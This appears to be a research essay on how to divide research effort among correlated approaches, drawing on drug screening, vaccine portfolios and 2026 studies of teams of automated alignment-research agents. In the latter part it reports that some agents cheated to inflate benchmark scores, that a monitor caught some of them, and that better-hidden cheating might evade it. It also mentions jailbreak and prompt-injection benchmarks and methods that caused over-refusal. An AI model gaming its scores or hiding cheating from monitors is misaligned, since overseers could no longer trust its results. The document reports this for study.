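
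Several weak tests don't easily replace one good one. Suppose 10% of compounds are good and each test passes the top 10%. With a single test that correlates 0.9 with the truth, a company has to screen 14 compounds to find each good one. With two tests that correlate 0.7 with the truth and with each other, it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6, 70. Compounds that pass the single test are also more likely to be good. Adding a second test can even make the compounds that pass less likely to be good, if it agrees closely with the first but has little relation to the truth. Tests that make different mistakes are more useful together, though fewer compounds will pass all of them.

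This could explain why cheaper screening didn't make drugs cheaper. Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies moved to fast tests on isolated molecules, which may predict effects in patients poorly. In the earlier period they call the golden age, researchers tested few drugs, often with crude experiments, but observed the effects directly in people. Companies could easily count the compounds they screened but could at best make an educated guess about how valid a new test was, so managers may have paid more attention to the number screened.

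Their second suggestion is that good tests fall out of use because they succeed. If a test predicts well which drugs will treat a disease, researchers find effective drugs and move on, until the diseases that remain are those with poor tests. Alignment research could develop in the same way if teams first solve the problems that have reliable benchmarks.

The evidence for this history is much weaker than the mathematics. Scannell and Bosley present the decline in validity as a hypothesis, and admit that nobody can measure validity precisely, because companies can't test large numbers of compounds in people. Their model also allows a different explanation, in which existing drugs raise the standard that a new one has to meet. Successes then become rarer, and the same tests produce more failures even if their validity hasn't changed. When they repeated the analysis with non-normal distributions,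 the results were often similar, but not always.

Some of the trouble may also have started before screening. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that companies choose many of their targets from published studies, whose results they often fail to reproduce. In one review of 53 landmark cancer studies, researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six. A company that starts from a false finding can run an excellent screen and still select compounds that act on the wrong target.

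The comparison between 0.1 of correlation and a tenfold increase in screening also leaves out how hard each would be to achieve. If agents make experiments ten times cheaper, a team can screen ten times as many candidates on about the same budget. A better test would be very valuable in the model, but there may be no known way to improve the benchmark. Where tests are already good, more screening can be a sensible use of cheap execution, because it has a large effect in the model when validity is high and good compounds are very rare.

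Scannell and Bosley recommend studying the validity of tests. Researchers could take diseases for which some approved drugs exist, run standard collections of those drugs through many early tests and see which tests would have selected them. Similarly, an alignment team could check a new deception benchmark before using it to choose among hundreds of untested methods. The team could assemble methods that experts have already checked thoroughly, including some that make models vague but no less deceptive, and see how the benchmark ranks them.

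## How much do extra approaches add when they can fail together?

Most of the calculations so far treated approaches as independent, but a team might test fifty methods for reducing deception that all depend on the model still knowing the truth under pressure.

Suppose that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and that each method has a 10% chance of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each method then has a 5% chance overall. If fifty such methods were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. If they share the assumption, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^50), or 49.7%, and adding more methods cannot raise it above 50%.

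The team does much better if it divides the fifty methods among several independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true:

| Independent assumptions | Methods on each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 25 | 71% |
| 5 | 10 | 86% |
| 10 | 5 | 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 92% |

Adding a second assumption makes the largest difference. Eighteen methods divided between two assumptions are more likely to produce at least one success than any number of methods that depend on one. If exactly one of the two assumptions must be true, then with 25 methods on each, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 93%.

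When a team can run only two methods, it hardly matters whether the methods share an assumption. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% if they do and 9.75% if they don't. A shared assumption becomes a serious problem when execution takes so few resources that the team can run dozens of methods.

### What a run of failures reveals

When approaches can fail together, each failure gives information about the others. After ten failures on one assumption, the chance that it is true falls from 50% to 26%, and the chance that the next method works falls from 5% to 2.6%. After twenty failures, the next method has only a 1.1% chance. A team working in batches can respond by moving to another assumption, while a team that runs all fifty methods at once can't. When assumptions are rivals, a failure on one makes the other more promising. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015)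 studies this case with a choice between two projects, of which only one can ever succeed.

It may be cheaper to test the assumption first. If the assumption is false, as it is in half of all cases, a team that runs fifty methods based on it wastes its money on all of them. A reliable test would therefore save the cost of 25 methods on average, or about $8,000 at the earlier figure of $322 each. The team would have to weigh that saving against the price of the test and the delay it causes.

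### When approaches differ in quality

Often a method doesn't simply work or fail, and the team wants the best of many. Suppose the methods' true values follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. Each value is then the sum of a part that all the methods share and a part of its own. Choosing the best method does nothing to improve the shared part, so the expected gain over the average method is:

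√(1 − ρ) × M(N)

As before, M(N) is the expected highest of N independent draws. At a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the gain is half what it would be for independent methods. The table gives the gain in standard deviations, assuming the team can identify the best method without error.

| Methods | Independent | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
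| 100 | 2.51 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.81 | 2.29 | 1.62 |

A thousand methods with a correlation of 0.75 are worth about as much as twelve independent ones.

Correlation between methods removes a larger share of the gain when the check is less reliable, because similar methods are harder to tell apart. With a check that correlates 0.9 with the true value of unrelated methods, the best-scoring of 100 independent methods has an expected value 2.26 standard deviations above the mean. If the methods correlate 0.75 with each other, that gain falls by 60%, to 0.90. With a check that correlates 0.5, the same correlation between methods reduces the gain by 72%, from 1.25 to 0.35.

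### Why rival teams choose similar projects

A single team could spread its work over different assumptions if it knew what they were, but competing teams may have a reason not to. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) started from the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that scientists working independently often make the same discovery. They pointed out that this doesn't prove waste, since any sensible programme of parallel research will sometimes produce two successes. The question is whether competition produces too many duplicate discoveries.

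In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams each choose a project from a line. Projects that are closer together have more highly correlated results, and projects far from the middle are unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that achieves it receives its full value. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under some symmetry conditions, the teams choose projects that are too close together.

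Suppose a solution is worth $1 million and the popular approach has a 40% chance of working. If two teams both use it, they succeed or fail together and split the prize, so each expects $200,000. One team could switch to an unusual approach with an independent 20% chance of working.

| | Both use the popular approach | One team switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is solved | 40% | 52% |
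| Expected prize of the team that might switch | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Expected prize of the other team | $200,000 | $360,000 |

Switching would add $120,000 to the expected value of the research, but neither team switches, because the one that did would lose $40,000. Its rival would get the benefit, because it would seldom have to share the prize.

The result depends on unusual projects having some disadvantage. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if unusual projects were as cheap and promising as popular ones, the teams' projects would differ as much as society would want. They call their conclusion tentative, and a later model in *The road not taken* is less pessimistic. It derives conditions under which competing firms pursue too little variety, too much or the right amount, and finds that fiercer competition increases variety and reduces duplication.

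Duplication can also independently confirm a discovery, which Dasgupta and Maskin leave out of their model as a separate matter. In alignment research, where a high score may be wrong, a second team that gets the same result by its own methods has done some of the checking.

### How a community should divide its work

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed. If they all choose crystallography for that reason, the community has no backup if the method fails.

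In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n chemists succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the highest chance the method can reach, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. With N chemists in total, the best number to assign to the likelier method is:

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

Suppose p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, k is 0.1, and there are 20 chemists. Thirteen should use crystallography and seven should build models, which gives a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% if all 20 use crystallography. In a group of seven or fewer, everyone should use crystallography.

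The more promising method's lead in researchers doesn't grow with the size of the community. In this example, crystallography should have about seven more chemists than model-building whether there are 20 chemists or 200. With 200, the best division is about 103 to 97, even though crystallography is twice as promising. Cheap execution has a similar effect to adding chemists, so it strengthens the case for giving less promising methods a substantial share of the work.

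Kitcher also asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. A chemist might then prefer the less likely method because fewer people would share the credit. With the numbers above, 18 chemists would end up working on crystallography and two on model-building, giving the community a 56% chance of success. Competing for the prize improves the community's chances, but too many chemists still choose the popular method, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

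A method may also need a critical mass of people before it has much chance of working. Nobody then gains by being the first to leave the popular method, so a large community can get stuck with it. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once. Someone who directs a hundred agents can easily move them all, but will know much less than Kitcher's chemists, who can all estimate each method's chances and recognise a correct answer.

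### When sharing results ends the search too early

Even if researchers start with different opinions, they may soon agree on the wrong approach. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They initially put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who favour the new treatment test it, and both happen to get mildly unfavourable results. Once all four have seen both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have fallen only to 56%, and they would have run another test.

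Zollman simulated communities of up to about a dozen researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new, better one. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community reached a conclusion faster but was more often wrong. When each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, findings that were misleading by chance spread more slowly, and someone was more likely to keep testing the new treatment. The model assumes that work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so a community that abandons the new treatment never discovers its mistake.

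Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting communication helps only when learning is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the benefit disappeared once the better option succeeded at least 52.5% of the time. The benefit was also tiny in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds. Limited communication raised that to 100% but took 1,977 rounds.

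Rosenstock and colleagues found that, across the models they examined, groups need a period in which people keep testing different options. They suggest better ways to get this than hiding results, such as requiring more evidence before anyone drops an option, or having some researchers keep exploring options that look worse. A team of agents could do the same by sharing every result while assigning a few agents to approaches that the others have dropped.

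### How many vaccines should a government back?

Governments faced a version of this problem in 2020, when they had to decide which COVID-19 vaccines to fund before trials had finished. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, advised them to fund factories for many candidates at once, so that production could start as soon as a vaccine was approved.

In Ahuja and colleagues' model, a vaccine succeeded only if nothing went wrong with COVID-19 vaccines in general, with its platform (the broad technology, such as RNA), with its subcategory of that platform, or with the vaccine itself. As of August 2020, they put the chance of avoiding a general problem at 90%. The chance of avoiding a platform problem was 80% for established technologies and 60% for RNA, which regulators had never approved for human use before the pandemic. The chance was 80% for avoiding a subcategory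 problem and, for a vaccine in the last phase of trials, 50% for avoiding problems of its own. An inactivated-virus vaccine in that phase therefore had an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 29%.

The next table compares the model's results with what the same vaccines would have achieved if their risks had been independent.

| Vaccines funded | Chance of at least one success | If the risks were independent |
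|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 48% | 49% |
| 4 | 66% | 72% |
| 8 | 79% | 88% |

With shared risks, it takes 24 vaccines to reach the 88% that eight would reach if their risks were independent. Thirty reach 89%, and the general risk caps the figure at 90% however many vaccines are added.

A candidate that is less likely to succeed can still be the better addition, as with the third vaccine selected in the model. The first two were an inactivated-virus vaccine and a viral-vector vaccine. Of the remaining candidates, a second inactivated-virus vaccine was the most likely to succeed, at 29%, compared with 22% for an RNA vaccine. But the RNA vaccine added slightly more to the chance of at least one success, 10.0 percentage points instead of 9.8, because it didn't share a platform with either of the first two.

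Ahuja and colleagues recommended that the United States back 27 vaccine candidates, Germany 21 and Chile 12, assuming that capacity cost $10 for each course it could produce in a year. These numbers are high because no single candidate was likely to succeed and each month of the pandemic was extremely costly. A second working vaccine was also useful because it meant more doses. The recommendation for the United States would fall to 12 candidates if capacity cost $40, and rise to 30 if early investment saved six months instead of three.

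The study also tested a higher correlation within subcategories. The recommended number rose to 30 for the United States and 23 for Chile, which Ahuja and colleagues explain as a need to diversify. It also rose because the test made some vaccines more likely to succeed. To raise the correlation, they doubled the risk of failure for each subcategory and halved it for each vaccine, intending to leave the overall chances of success unchanged. But for a vaccine on an established platform that had not yet reached human trials, this would raise the chance of success from 8% to 25%, making many weak candidates worth funding.

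Several vaccines succeeded, including the RNA ones. Ahuja and colleagues say this may have been luck, or they may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation. One pandemic isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. They acknowledge that diversification had not been critical so far, although nobody could have known that in advance.

### Where independence can come from

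Vaccines can be grouped by known platforms, but nobody has grouped alignment methods in the same way. Dung and Mai (2025) made a start in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, comparing seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions but also differ notably.

Dung and Mai consider using several techniques on one AI system, so that if one fails another may still prevent harm. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. For example, if one technique fails 10% of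 the time, adding a second with an independent 30% failure rate cuts the joint risk to 3%, while adding one that fails 10% of the time, but always together with the first, leaves it at 10%.

The most direct way to make approaches less likely to fail together is to base them on different assumptions. Suppose a team has already tried 25 methods that work only if the model knows the truth under pressure. In the opening example, 25 more would raise the chance of success by only three percentage points. Methods that check the model's statements against outside documents might work even if the model has lost track of the truth. The team would do better to run 25 of these instead if the assumption behind them has more than about a 7% chance of being true. Researchers can prepare for such choices by writing down what each method assumes, grouping methods that share an assumption, and trying a few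 from each group before adding more to any of them.

Teams can also vary the models and data they use. If every experiment uses Gemma-2-2B, a quirk of that model can skew all the results. An error in the training data can do the same if every method trains on the same thousand examples. Asking different AI models to propose methods may produce more varied ideas, although agents can still converge on the same few.

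Separate institutions help if they bring different habits and incentives, but they help less if they read the same papers and compete for the same credit. Some risks would remain even if their habits and incentives differed. One condition Dung and Mai consider is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the drawbacks of making a system safe, such as lower performance. Fifty technically unrelated methods could all go unused for that reason.

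A team can measure some of the overlap between the failures of methods it has already tested. If two methods each miss 20% of a model's deceptive answers and their failures are independent, both should miss the same answer about 4% of the time. If both miss the same 15% of answers, the second method adds little protection. Two methods that look independent in the test may still fail together on a kind of deception that nobody thought to include.

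## What have teams of automated alignment researchers shown?

The two Anthropic studies of automated alignment researchers, from April and August 2026, both used problems that a program could score, so they show what is possible when execution and evaluation both take little effort.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen and colleagues chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the problem imitates this by having a small, weak model label the training data for a larger, stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to do better than the weak one instead of copying its mistakes. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

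The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has closed half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, those scores correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

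The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. A training run took less than two hours, so each agent had time for more than forty runs in a row. One agent working alone would have needed 33 days to work the same number of hours.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour. The agents cost about the same, at $18,000, but made much more progress. The comparison favours the agents in one way, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the existing ones.

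One of the agents' simpler methods kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

### What happened without assigned directions

Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, posted its findings to a shared forum, and uploaded its code so that the other agents could download and build on it. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic's summary, they suggested that one agent use tools that examine a model's internal workings and that another give some training examples more weight than others.

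A second team of nine agents worked without assigned directions. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, though this was still almost three times the human PGR.

To find out why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and then measured how evenly the agents were spread across the families over time. The agents with directions stayed spread out, while those without soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This fits the earlier calculations, in which extra approaches add little if they share an assumption. But the comparison involved only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

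### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could submit an unlimited number of predictions for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set part of the search, so the score of 0.97 is probably too high. Testing the methods on data the agents never used is a better check.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging answers in mathematics and programming. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

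| | Chat (used in the search) | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | not listed | 0.75 | worse than the weak teacher |

The score of 0.47 was still double the human baseline. The second method failed on programming because it relied heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse there than in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. The method corrects the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences, and on this data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of measuring them, so a better version might have worked. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method,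 but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it and 0.93 for another method.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, covered ten problems instead of one. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and revealing private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent made about 30 attempts per problem, one after another, for a total of about 150 scored methods per problem. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

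Four other agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a guide to existing methods, which every AAR could read. The AARs posted their results and code to a forum, and a leaderboard ranked all the methods. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a file recording what the agent had already tried.

The agents had to find methods that improved a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

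Using several benchmarks mattered because methods developed with only one carried over poorly to others. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, a team could see its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% of the gap on the other. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with one benchmark, also made almost no improvement on average on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

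In the main experiment, the top method for every failure beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The method Chen and colleagues chose for each failure also worked on a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost all the simulated conversations.

The methods probably made models worse at following instructions. The score for this fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but their check could detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

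### How much did the later attempts add?

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also tested some lower-ranked methods in simulated conversations. An AI judge scored the model's worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
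| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Although every method on the leaderboard had a positive benchmark score, the one near the bottom made deception worse. Methods near the middle were about as good as the winners in conversation, so searching further raised benchmark scores but did little for behaviour in a different setting. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains level off. These small models may also have had little room left to improve.

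Longer runs had diminishing returns too. In another experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in each of two larger models. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, then submitted 112 more without beating it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the score reached 17.1 after one day and 21.6 by the end of the week. Many methods in both runs scored higher, but Chen and colleagues rejected them because the models had started refusing harmless requests.

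The August study also came closer than the April one to success on a production model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this same audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall.

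### Were the agents better than human researchers?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a detailed proposal. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented them under the same rules that applied to the agents.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

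The researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't correct a mistake or adjust a setting, whereas an agent could do so about thirty times. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as direct. They also warn that the agents' score is biased upwards, because it is the best of about 150 noisy results.

The agents would probably have won even if their ideas were no better than the researchers'. There were about four human ideas and 150 agent methods for each failure. If all of them were independent draws from the same distribution of quality, the best would come from an agent about 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. The result is good evidence that making many attempts can find a strong method, but weak evidence about whether a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one.

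In another experiment, Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the first idea from that of later improvements. They started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully before changing it. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from the chance to try again. However, the agents were free to abandon the human idea after giving it a fair trial.

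Some agents in both studies tried to raise their scores by cheating. In the April study, the researchers detected the cheating and disqualified those entries. In the August study, a monitor identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Only one of these reached the top three for its problem, and none was a reported winner. The agents didn't try hard to hide what they were doing, so the monitor might have missed an agent that hid its cheating better.

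### Why did directions help in April but not in August?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a team should assign its agents different approaches.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A different vague direction for each agent | One detailed human idea per team, or a different one for each agent |
| Effect on variety | Agents stayed spread out | Five different ideas widened the search only briefly |
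| Effect on the score | Faster progress and a higher final score | No detectable gain |
| Teams compared | One with directions, one without | 30 with one idea and 30 without; a separate test had seven teams of each kind |

The separate test in August used jailbreaks. Seven teams got no idea from a human, seven got one idea that all five agents shared, and seven got a different idea for each agent. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families. At the start, the methods from teams with five ideas were as varied as if they were spread evenly across 3.7 families, compared with 2.8 for teams with one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, the figure was 1.3 for all three kinds of team.

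One explanation is that the August experiment didn't keep the search varied for long enough to test whether variety helps. In April, the agents given directions kept trying different approaches. In August, they could see the leaderboard and copy whatever was winning, so they soon converged on similar approaches despite having five different starting points.

Agents may also do better with vague directions than with detailed ideas. While preparing the April study, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Most of the ideas clustered in a few directions, and many that sounded reasonable failed in practice. The agents did much worse with this pool than with only a vague direction, which let them form ideas as they worked. The August result fits this, since the human proposals were detailed recipes.

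The problems also differed. Sycophancy already had a well-known remedy, and 98% of the agents' methods for it were versions of that remedy. Weak-to-strong supervision had no standard solution. Agents lose little by converging on a standard method if it is close to the best one. The shared literature survey in August may have given the agents useful variety at the start, or it may have led them all to the same methods.

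Chen and colleagues also report that variety was not associated with performance. Across the ten failures, variety stayed about level or fell slightly while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence against variety, because a team's best score so far cannot fall, however narrow its search. The teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, when their methods were slightly more varied. But early gains are usually the easiest, so this doesn't show that variety caused them. A better test would compare several teams that search broadly with several that search narrowly on the same problem.

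In one run for each failure, the study rejected any proposal that an AI judge found too predictable. On sycophancy, this run scored higher on the benchmark than the ordinary run, but its winner behaved worse in simulated conversations. On power seeking, where a model tries to gain influence or resources it doesn't need, the two runs had similar benchmark scores, but the winner from the run with the judge was much safer in conversation. One run per failure is too few to settle whether forcing agents to be original is worthwhile.

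A less strict way to keep agents working on different directions is to let them choose their own but forbid duplicates. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), each agent takes a numbered place in a shared workspace, looks at the approaches other agents have claimed, and declares a different one. The agents still share their findings while they work.

### Does sharing help?

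Chen and colleagues tested the forum by removing it from a run on sycophancy. The five agents closed 17.1% of the gap without it, compared with 23.3% when they could read each other's results. This suggests that sharing helps, but each figure comes from a single run. In another run in the same experiment, the agents had no internet access but kept a stored copy of the literature survey. They closed 29.4% of the gap, more than the team with the full setup. Losing the internet probably didn't make the agents better researchers, so differences of six points can easily arise by chance.

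*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from more than 8,000 agent runs, mostly with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. The 12 tasks included writing fast programs and completing formal proofs, and each was scored automatically. Agents on a team shared a forum, while lone agents had no contact with other agents. The table shows four of the tasks; higher scores are better.

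| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Completing formal proofs | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Finding a source of groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Speeding up one step of a language model | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Sharing helped most on tasks where a lone agent rarely got far, such as the formal proofs. It didn't help in the last row, where almost every attempt failed completely and the agents had little to share.

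Teams can win despite making fewer independent attempts, as the earlier formula for the best of N draws (the average plus M(N) standard deviations) shows. In the network task, a lone agent scores 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. With 100 lone agents, M(N) is 2.51, so the best should score about 82. The measured score was 81.5. A team of ten averages 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. With ten teams, M(N) is 1.54, so the best should score about 92. The measured score was 95.1.

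Dividing 100 agents into teams of ten reduces M(N) by 0.97. If the scores of teams and lone agents vary equally, teams are better whenever sharing raises the average by more than 0.97 standard deviations. With only 20 agents, sharing would have to raise the average by 1.30. This model correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It was least accurate where many attempts failed or where scores were near a ceiling.

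Ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. The agents' tendency to follow one another may explain this. In their posts, they agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. As in Zollman's simulations, a large team that shares everything can settle on one solution too soon, whereas separate teams can settle on different ones.

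The evidence on large teams is limited because Wang and colleagues ran only one or two teams of 100 agents on each task. The forum listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, so a large team might do better with a better forum.

How agents share findings also matters. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. These teams did worse than both the forum teams and the lone agents, because workers had to wait for the manager and learned about each other's findings only through it. Wen and colleagues found in trial runs that a fixed workflow held agents back. Without one, the agents tested an idea's premise with a small experiment before running a full one. They also did best when every finding was copied into their own workspace, where they could browse it, rather than kept in a database they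 had to search.

### One long run or several short ones?

A team can also spend its budget on longer runs. Wang and colleagues compared the options on the network task, with 12 agent-hours for each:

| Use of 12 agent-hours | Average result |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| Better of two lone agents, 6 hours each | 57.6 |
| Team of two sharing a forum, 6 hours each | 57.4 |

Running a lone agent for 12 hours instead of six raised its average by less than a point, while adding a second agent raised the average by about five points. Sharing made no difference with two agents, so the gain came from having another attempt. The six-hour figures come from the halfway point of 12-hour runs, so an agent that knew it had only six hours might have worked differently.

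*ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, also found that they made most of their progress early. Improvement usually levelled off after about nine hours, and the agents then spent much of their effort debugging and repeating similar experiments.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied why runs get stuck. They ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and using much more compute didn't close the gaps. They mapped the solutions by similarity and found that each run stayed mostly in one region, which they call an "idea basin". An agent that starts with a poor idea may therefore spend days refining it.

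They then compared three ways to spend the same budget on 13 research and engineering tasks. The budgets ranged from about $60 to $1,000 a run. After rescaling the results on each task to run from 0 to 1, they found these averages:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four runs, each a quarter as long | 0.54 |
| Alternating parallel and sequential phases | 0.78 |

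The third strategy starts four agents from scratch and keeps the one with the highest score. That agent continues alone until the run has used a third of its total budget. The program then makes four copies of the agent's files and starts a fresh agent on each, without the earlier conversation. It keeps the best of these four, which continues alone until the run has used two-thirds of the budget, when the program repeats the copying and selection. Each of the three parallel phases uses about 24% of the budget, which leaves about 28% for agents working alone.

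Both parts of the method helped. On 11 of the tasks, a single run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation raised the score to 0.55, copying the agent raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The new agents keep the useful work but can look at it without the old agent's reasoning. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) cites similar evidence that agents given a history of failed attempts solve far fewer tasks than agents that start without one. Records of failures can still improve forecasts of later experiments, so a team may want to store them without showing them all to every new agent.

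On the averages that Cai and colleagues report, four short runs did better than one long run on nine tasks, worse on three and equally well on one. The long run had the clearest advantage on a code-breaking task, where it also beat the alternating strategy. Some problems may need a long series of steps that a short run can't finish.

The best number of parallel agents can also look different early in a project than at the end. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents tried to reduce the number of processor cycles a program needed. After a quarter of the budget, the groups with more parallel agents were 337 cycles behind the group with the fewest, but by the end they were within four cycles of it.

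### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores them. Its users choose how many candidates to generate and test at once. Running many at once makes the proposals more varied, because most of them start before the latest results arrive. Google Cloud recommends these starting points:

| Problem | Candidates at once |
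|---|---|
| Refining one particular solution | 1 |
| Tuning an approach that people understand well | 3–5 |
| A general problem with no known pattern | 8–12 |
| Many solutions that look best locally but aren't | 15–25 |

Google Cloud suggests starting with ten candidates at once and running more if the score stops improving. It also recommends running more if each test takes over five minutes and fewer if each takes under ten seconds, which is consistent with the theory of batches. Beyond 30 candidates, requests to the language model have to queue, so each request takes longer.

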